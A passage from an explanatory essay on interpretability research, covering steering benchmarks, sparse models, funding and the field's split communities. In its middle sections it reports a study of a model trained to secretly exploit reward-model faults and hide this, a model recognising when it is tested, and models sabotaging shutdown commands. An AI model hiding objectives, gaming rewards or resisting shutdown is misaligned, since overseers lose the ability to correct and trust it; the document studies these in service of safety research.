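Telling the model in the prompt to include the concept scored best, averaging about 0.89. Two kinds of fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples, scored about 0.74 and 0.62. Sparse autoencoder features scored about 0.17, although the concepts came from published labels of those same features. The researchers also tested how well each method could detect a concept, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Autoencoder features scored about 0.70, compared with 0.94 for the difference between the average activations with and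 without the concept.

Part of the trouble was the choice of features, because a feature that responds to a concept does not necessarily make the model write about that concept. Later in 2025, Dana Arad and colleagues instead selected features by their effect on the output, and steering worked two to three times better. Even with that improvement, the autoencoders would still score below prompting on AxBench.

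Prompting has weaknesses that AxBench does not measure. Barez and colleagues note that models can lose track of instructions in long conversations, and that a prompt leaves the model itself unchanged, so an attacker who gets around the prompt can use all of the model's capabilities. But anyone who proposes an interpretability method for steering now has to show that it improves on prompting in ways such as these.

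In all these tests, researchers choose the concept in advance, which favours simple methods. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), someone who already knows what to look for can collect examples and train a probe, but an autoencoder might be more useful to someone who does not know what is wrong with a model.

### An audit for a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested that situation. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to find out what was wrong with the model.

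The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues wrote documents describing 52 invented faults in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the language model on these documents, then trained it to exploit most of the faults and to avoid revealing that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit faults that appeared only in the documents. This suggests that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, as well as specific habits.

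The four teams had three days to find the objective. The three that could inspect the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Amodei mentions the exercise as an early success and says that some of the winning teams made productive use of interpretability tools.

The result does not show how much those tools contributed, because the losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights. The data included documents that described the faults, and the winning teams found important clues in them. An objective that arose by accident would probably not come with such documents. A better comparison would give at least two teams the weights without the data and at least two others the data without the weights. Still, the audit is closer to the problem that worries Amodei than a contest over known concepts, and a method can clearly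 fail it.

### Usefulness as the standard

Partly because of results like these, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that progress had disappointed them and that most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters, such as long chains of reasoning and autonomous action.

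*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks researchers to start with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then choose a "proxy task" that measures progress toward it on current models. The hidden-objective audit is one such task. The paper also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompts, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when these fail. In an interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, Nanda called probes a "really boring technique" that works.

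One of the team's examples involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised when researchers were testing it, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition and suppressed it to see what the model did when it was less aware of being in a test. They did not need to know how Claude recognises a test to do this. But a model that stops mentioning tests may still have noticed one, so they had to take care that they had suppressed the recognition and not only the mention of it.

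Sometimes a simple method also provides an explanation. In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated reports that language models had sabotaged a shutdown command in order to finish their tasks, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. They read one model's written reasoning, in which it seemed confused about which instruction mattered more. When they stated clearly that the shutdown came first, the model complied. This result answers the kind of what-if question Woodward asks for, without reference to neurons.

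*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the programme but warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. A team that keeps improving its score at finding planted objectives might get no better at finding real ones. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that people can almost never say in advance how a major breakthrough will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work that way. Nanda's team allows projects that start from curiosity, but wants researchers to limit the time they spend on them and check their findings with a proxy task.

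In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for the whole field. They call interpretability work actionable if its findings lead people to do something they would not otherwise have done, for a purpose outside interpretability. They judge this by how precisely the work states the action (concreteness) and how strong the evidence is that the action helps (validation). A procedure with its settings is concrete, unlike the vague claim that a finding "could inform safety research".

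| Concreteness | Validation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between two names, which other researchers built on |
| High | Low | Detailed proposals for checking scientific models, which nobody has yet tested |
| High | High | Methods for editing facts in a model, or teaching chess players ideas found inside a chess network |

Orgad and colleagues consider work in the first row essential for new ideas, but they want more of it to lead to practical uses. They recommend comparing every proposed action with prompting and fine-tuning. They also expect practical tests to improve explanations, because a finding that works in practice is less likely to be an illusion produced by the method of analysis.

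Fact editing is an awkward example for that last claim, because Hase and colleagues showed that successfully editing a fact does not confirm where the model stores it. Practical success is good evidence for an explanation only when rival explanations predict failure, so researchers still need the experiments that Craver asks for.

### Networks that people build to be readable

Unlike neuroscientists, machine learning researchers can redesign what they study to make it easier to explain, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks they should. In 2019 she argued that people who make serious decisions about others should stop explaining black boxes and use models they can read. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, while any other explanation is wrong about some cases, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

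Her best-known example is about predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. Some American courts used COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that may draw on more than 130 facts about a person. Rudin and her colleagues found a set of rules that was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- or aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences,
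- or of any age with more than three earlier offences,

and no arrest otherwise. A defendant can check these facts and dispute them. The rules may still be unjust, but their injustice is in plain view.

Rudin also had a general reason to expect such models to exist. When many models fit the same data about equally well, she argued, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Breiman had taken the same fact as a warning against reading too much into any one model.

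This is more convincing for a table of ages and offences than for photographs. A single pixel means nothing on its own, and nobody has managed to write short rules for recognising a cat. The concept bottleneck is a compromise that forces a network to base its output on human concepts. A network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays, for example, might first have to score features such as bone spurs, then calculate the grade from those scores alone. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct the score and get a new grade. But people have to choose the concepts and label examples of them, and the step from pixels to a bone spur score is still opaque.

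In November 2025 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models readable without choosing the concepts in advance. They trained small transformers on computer code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections has fewer ways to take part in unrelated tasks, so the researchers expected the circuits to be easier to separate.

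One task was to close a piece of quoted text in the programming language Python. If the text begins with a single quotation mark, it must end with one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit they found works in two steps:

1. One neuron becomes active at either kind of mark. Another has a positive value at a double mark and a negative value at a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. That value decides which mark the model writes.

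The researchers replaced each activation outside the circuit with its average over all kinds of training text, and the model could still do the task. This test is stricter than Wang and colleagues', which used averages over similar sentences that could still contain the information that the next word should be a name. For the tasks in the OpenAI study, ordinary networks with a similar error needed circuits about 16 times as large.

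Gao compares such circuits, which have perhaps half a dozen neurons and attention channels, with Wang and colleagues' circuit, which has 26 heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. He concedes the comparison is not quite fair, because his team built new networks to be readable while Wang and colleagues explained an existing one. He also says neurons chosen at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

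The OpenAI researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Part of the reason is that computer chips handle full tables of numbers much better than tables of mostly zeros, so better engineering might narrow the gap. The researchers also did not know how to keep the models readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by commercial standards.

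No company is likely to replace its main product with a model that costs 100 times as much to run. Gao expects sparse models to be useful mainly for research. If people fully understood a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, they might learn how to make a readable GPT-2. His team is also trying to link sparse models to ordinary ones, so that a circuit in a sparse model could explain a behaviour of an ordinary one. The team would then have to show that the ordinary model works the same way, a problem neuroscientists also face when they use networks as models of the brain.

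### Six directions for research

Barez and colleagues sort current research into six orientations, which differ more in their aims than in their methods, so the same probe can serve several. They rate each orientation on how soon it is likely to be useful, how well it works on large models, and how hard it would be for a deceptive model to defeat.

| Orientation | Main aim | Time to impact | Copes with large models | Robustness to deception |
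|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Safety measures that work without complete understanding | Short | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | A complete causal account of the network | Long | Low | High |
| Developmental | A scientific account of how networks learn | Long | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predicting and redirecting what a network learns | Medium | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Medium | High | Low |
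| Automated | Programs that find and describe a network's parts | Short | Medium | Low |

These ratings are the judgement of researchers who know the field, not measurements. The high rating for ambitious work depends on that work succeeding. A researcher who had explained nine tenths of a network could still miss a deceptive part in the rest.

Introspective methods are the easiest to use, because anyone can ask a model why it gave an answer. The model may produce a plausible story, as Claude did when it described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. Training can make such reports more accurate, and researchers have trained models to disclose hidden objectives. But a model with a hidden objective could lie about it, so Barez and colleagues would not accept a model's denial that it has one. They recommend treating models' reports as hypotheses and testing them by intervention. If a model reports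 that a certain fact determined its answer, changing the model's internal representation of that fact should change the answer.

Automated methods could describe millions of features, far more than people could read about. Usually, one model describes a feature and another predicts the feature's activity from the description. An error in the first model can affect every description it writes. High prediction scores do not rule out such errors, since Heap and colleagues got similar scores from networks with random weights. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts check a random sample of the descriptions, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automated method has flagged.

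Barez and colleagues advise teams to choose an approach by purpose, and to combine approaches where they can. They say a team that has to make a current product safer should take the pragmatic approach, while a team that wants to guarantee that a model will never behave harmfully needs the ambitious one. They expect the ambitious approach to be slow and hard to apply to large models, but Amodei wants something close to that guarantee within a few years. Barez and colleagues do not say how much money and effort each approach should get, which they call an open, non-technical problem.

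## 2023 to 2026: who pays for interpretability and what gets published

Barez and colleagues left open how much money and effort each kind of interpretability should get. Any answer depends partly on how much the field gets now, and papers are easier to count than people or money.

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, counted papers at ACL and EMNLP, the two main conferences on natural language processing (NLP). Since 2020 both have had a separate category for interpretability and analysis. It grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, faster than any other category that existed throughout those years. The category accounts for 477 of the 6,994 papers in their list by topic, or about 6.8%.

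The category covers any paper whose main aim is to understand how language systems behave, including work on when they fail, even without examining their internals. But the figures leave out the general machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the forums and company websites where many mechanistic interpretability researchers publish. There appears to be no comparable figure for machine learning as a whole.

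Only a rough figure is available for charitable funding. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had given "millions" in grants for mechanistic interpretability. That figure does not include what companies spend on their own teams.

### Whether other researchers use the findings

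Critics often complain that interpretability has little effect on how people build language models. Mosbach and colleagues tested this with citations and a survey. They collected every ACL and EMNLP paper from 2018 to 2023, along with the papers they cited and the papers that cited them, 185,384 in all.

A few famous papers can dominate an average, so they compared topics by the chance that a random paper on one topic has more citations than a random paper on another from the same year. Suppose three papers on topic A have 2, 5 and 9 citations, and three on topic B have 1, 4 and 100. B's average is much higher, but the A paper has more citations in five of the nine possible pairs, or 56%. In 2023 an interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than one on machine translation. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better that year.

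Within the two conferences, interpretability papers received 2,283 citations, of which only 846 (37%) came from other interpretability papers, a share that is not unusual for a topic at these conferences. In papers on large language models, 11.2% of the references were to interpretability papers, compared with 1.3% in papers on detecting opinions and emotions in text.

Because a citation may be only a polite mention in an introduction, Mosbach and colleagues used labels from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers that marks some citations as highly influential. They examined 456 papers on other topics that had a highly influential citation to one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. More than a third proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce bias in a model. This shows that some researchers build on interpretability work, but not that it is common, because the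 sample included only papers that already carried the label. Of the 50 most cited papers on other topics, 28 had no highly influential citation to any interpretability paper. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the most influential work in NLP cites interpretability research but is probably not driven by it.

They also surveyed 138 people between March and June 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. All but five considered it important. Most thought that NLP would have advanced more slowly over the previous five years without it, but few thought progress would have been impossible.

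| Effect on the respondent's work | Works on interpretability | Works on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Provides research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their picture of what models can and cannot do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Of the respondents, 72% called interpretability very important for research on bias, but 31% called it unimportant for engineering large language models. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. This may be because they know the field better, or because outsiders read only its best papers.

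The respondents were volunteers, so people interested in the subject were probably overrepresented. About 41% were PhD students, five were full professors, and only one was an industry practitioner who did not do research. One respondent raised a more basic objection, that research can be useful without being the best use of limited time and money. Researchers cannot settle that by surveying people on whether interpretability is important. They would need to compare methods, as in the comparisons between sparse autoencoders and simple probes.

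Other respondents objected to measuring usefulness at all. "It's cool! That's enough for me," one wrote.

### What reviewers reward

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretability by what it enables people to do, and they blame part of the problem on incentives. In their view, reviewers will accept a paper because its method is new, without asking for an application. A paper that solves a practical problem with an existing method may do worse, because reviewers can dismiss it as "merely engineering".

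They also think the field lacks a clear signal of success. A new method for labelling photographs has to beat older ones on a benchmark, but interpretability researchers have no agreed test like that. Some have begun to build such tests, including MIB, a 2025 benchmark that compares methods for finding circuits and for finding where a network stores a particular quantity. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability to have the discipline that benchmarks impose on the rest of machine learning, although Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that machine learning researchers had begun to excuse weak arguments when the results were strong.

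They describe a cycle in which nobody rewards practical tests, so methods go untested, engineers have little reason to adopt them, and researchers learn nothing from their use. Many studies also examine only how a small model chooses a single next word, while people use models to write whole answers. Engineers who want to try a method often need specialist software and detailed knowledge of the model's internals.

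Their main figure comes from a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML in 2025. For 21.8% of the submissions, at least one reviewer said the work was not actionable enough. It is hard to know what this implies for the wider field. Researchers chose to submit to a workshop about practical use, so papers elsewhere may be less practical, but one critical reviewer was enough for a paper to count. Comparing acceptance rates for new methods and for applications of old ones would test the claim about incentives more directly.

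Mosbach, Saphra and Wiegreffe all co-wrote the paper, so its agreement with their earlier work is not independent support. The paper also puts more weight on the negative side of Mosbach's results, stressing that interpretability work is mostly cited for its ideas and not for changing how people train, design or evaluate models.

### What companies pay for, and what they keep closed

Companies have several reasons to want explanations. Retraining a faulty model is expensive and may introduce new faults, so changing only the part responsible would save money. Orgad and colleagues consider this one of the most promising uses of interpretability, though not yet fully practical. Explanations can also help engineers choose training data. In a 2025 robotics study, researchers estimated which training demonstrations had made a robot perform worse, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the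 original data.

Customers may want explanations too. A radiologist deciding whether to trust a diagnosis needs to know whether it rests on medically relevant features, and a list of important pixels doesn't show that. Safety is another motive, and it is why Amodei wants Anthropic to be able to detect most problems in its models.

Investors think interpretability can make money. Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's report on his essay. That valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn and doesn't show how much it spends on research.

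The same companies limit what others can learn about their models. Most interpretability methods need a network's weights and activations, which the makers of the most powerful models usually keep secret. If the companies released these, a competitor could copy the model and other people could remove its safeguards. But Orgad and colleagues point out that much of the worry about safety is about these models.

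Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could challenge the "Clock" account of modular addition because they could download the trained networks. Outsiders cannot download Claude 3.5 Haiku to check Anthropic's account of its step from Dallas to Texas. They can try Anthropic's method on an open model, as Hugging Face did with the J-space, but a failure there might only mean that the two models work differently.

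Commercial pressure probably also favours findings that help a product. A probe that detects harmful requests with little compute is more immediately useful than an account of how a model adds two numbers. This pressure isn't decisive, because OpenAI has paid for research on sparse models that are far too expensive to replace its products, and Google DeepMind has published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Still, companies choose what they publish, so nobody outside them knows how many attempts at explanation failed.

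A company that sells interpretability, such as Goodfire, has an interest in reporting that networks are readable. Goodfire's evidence about language models came from openly available ones, so the account inneratom-ai could apply the same measurement to 23 models and dispute part of the conclusion within weeks.

### Two communities with one subject

Money and publishing habits also help explain why two groups spent several years studying language models separately. The older group, NLP researchers, was publishing analyses of what networks learn about grammar by 2016. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which quickly became one of the most popular at their conferences.

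The newer group grew out of Olah's work on image networks. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, then the usual way to explain an image network. Tracing circuits was new in research on image networks. When his group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021, other researchers were already studying those models' neurons, attention heads and internal representations.

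They could easily have overlooked this work. At the time, machine learning researchers tended to treat language as an application and images as the core of their subject. Saphra found that papers at ICML in 2020 were more than three times as likely to cite the main computer vision conference as to cite any of the NLP conferences.

Many people came to interpretability from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, because they believed language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared their findings would help people build more dangerous systems. NLP researchers who followed only journals and conferences often didn't know this community existed.

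When the newcomers began publishing at conferences, members of the older group accused them of rediscovering known results. One researcher joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that a 2023 paper by Hendrycks and others ignored about five years of research on the same topics.

A popular guide by Nanda credited activation patching to the 2022 work by Meng's team on where models recall facts, but two other groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. NLP researchers had also discovered by 2019 that a probe could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gave a similar warning in 2025. Several popular guides to the field began with work from 2021, so researchers who started there would have missed the earlier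 warning.

Saphra and Wiegreffe support the charge with examples and social media posts rather than a count, and they come from the older community themselves. They also accept that some newer work went further. Earlier researchers had described what individual attention heads do, while Anthropic's work on "induction heads" explained how heads work together. Given the sequence A B A B A, some heads find an earlier A and others pick out what came after it, so the model predicts B.

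The term "mechanistic" has lost most of its technical meaning. Strictly, a mechanistic explanation should identify causes inside the network, but researchers now also use the word for any study of a model's internals, for work by members of the newer community, or for interpretability in general. Saphra and Wiegreffe partly attribute this to money and recruitment. Funders need people to fund, many students want to work on "mechanistic" projects, and NLP researchers adopted the label to join a community with more energy and resources than their own.

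A field that depends on a few funders and companies can change direction suddenly. After Anthropic's promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, many researchers took up the method, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone. By 2025 Google DeepMind was cutting back its work on the method. Saphra and Wiegreffe also warned that people concerned about AI risk might lose faith in mechanistic interpretability, and that some of the field's funding could then disappear.

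### How neuroscience pays for explanation

Governments and medical charities pay for most neuroscience. They don't sell what neuroscientists study, so neuroscientists don't have to compete with colleagues who can improve a product without understanding it. Public funders can also support slow projects that have no customers, such as the first map of a worm's nervous system, which took 15 years.

Public funding also has problems. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) describes a "febrile" mood at that year's meeting of the BRAIN Initiative, the American programme that President Obama launched to develop better tools for studying the brain. The tools, maps and models had improved, but funding was going up and down. Medical funders also hope for treatments, which Mineault thinks are still hard to develop from neuroscience. So neuroscientists also face demands for practical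 results, although they can answer that a brain, unlike a neural network, can't be repaired by retraining.

Medical priorities may influence which parts of neuroscience use AI. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, mapped neuroscience papers since the 1970s by the similarity of their texts. AI and neuroscience were still growing together, and since the 1990s they had been especially closely linked in research on diseases such as Parkinson's, in which neurons gradually die. But Fontaine also traced citations and found that AI tools developed in one part of neuroscience tended to stay there.

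In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, looked at citations between the two fields. He found that the connection is real and growing but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, while much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. He thinks AI's recent achievements owe surprisingly little to neuroscience in how the systems work. Interpretability also draws on older neuroscience, since two of its main borrowings, Marr's levels and the lesion experiment, are decades old.

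The Transmitter also published two replies. One argues that citations may underestimate the influence of neuroscience, because people carry ideas between fields when they move. An engineer who trained as a neuroscientist might design a network with the brain in mind and cite only other engineers. The other reply stresses that the number of AI papers inspired by the brain is rising. The connection can still be narrow if AI as a whole is growing faster. If such papers went from 100 out of 1,000 to 200 out of 5,000, their number would double while their share fell from 10% to 4%.
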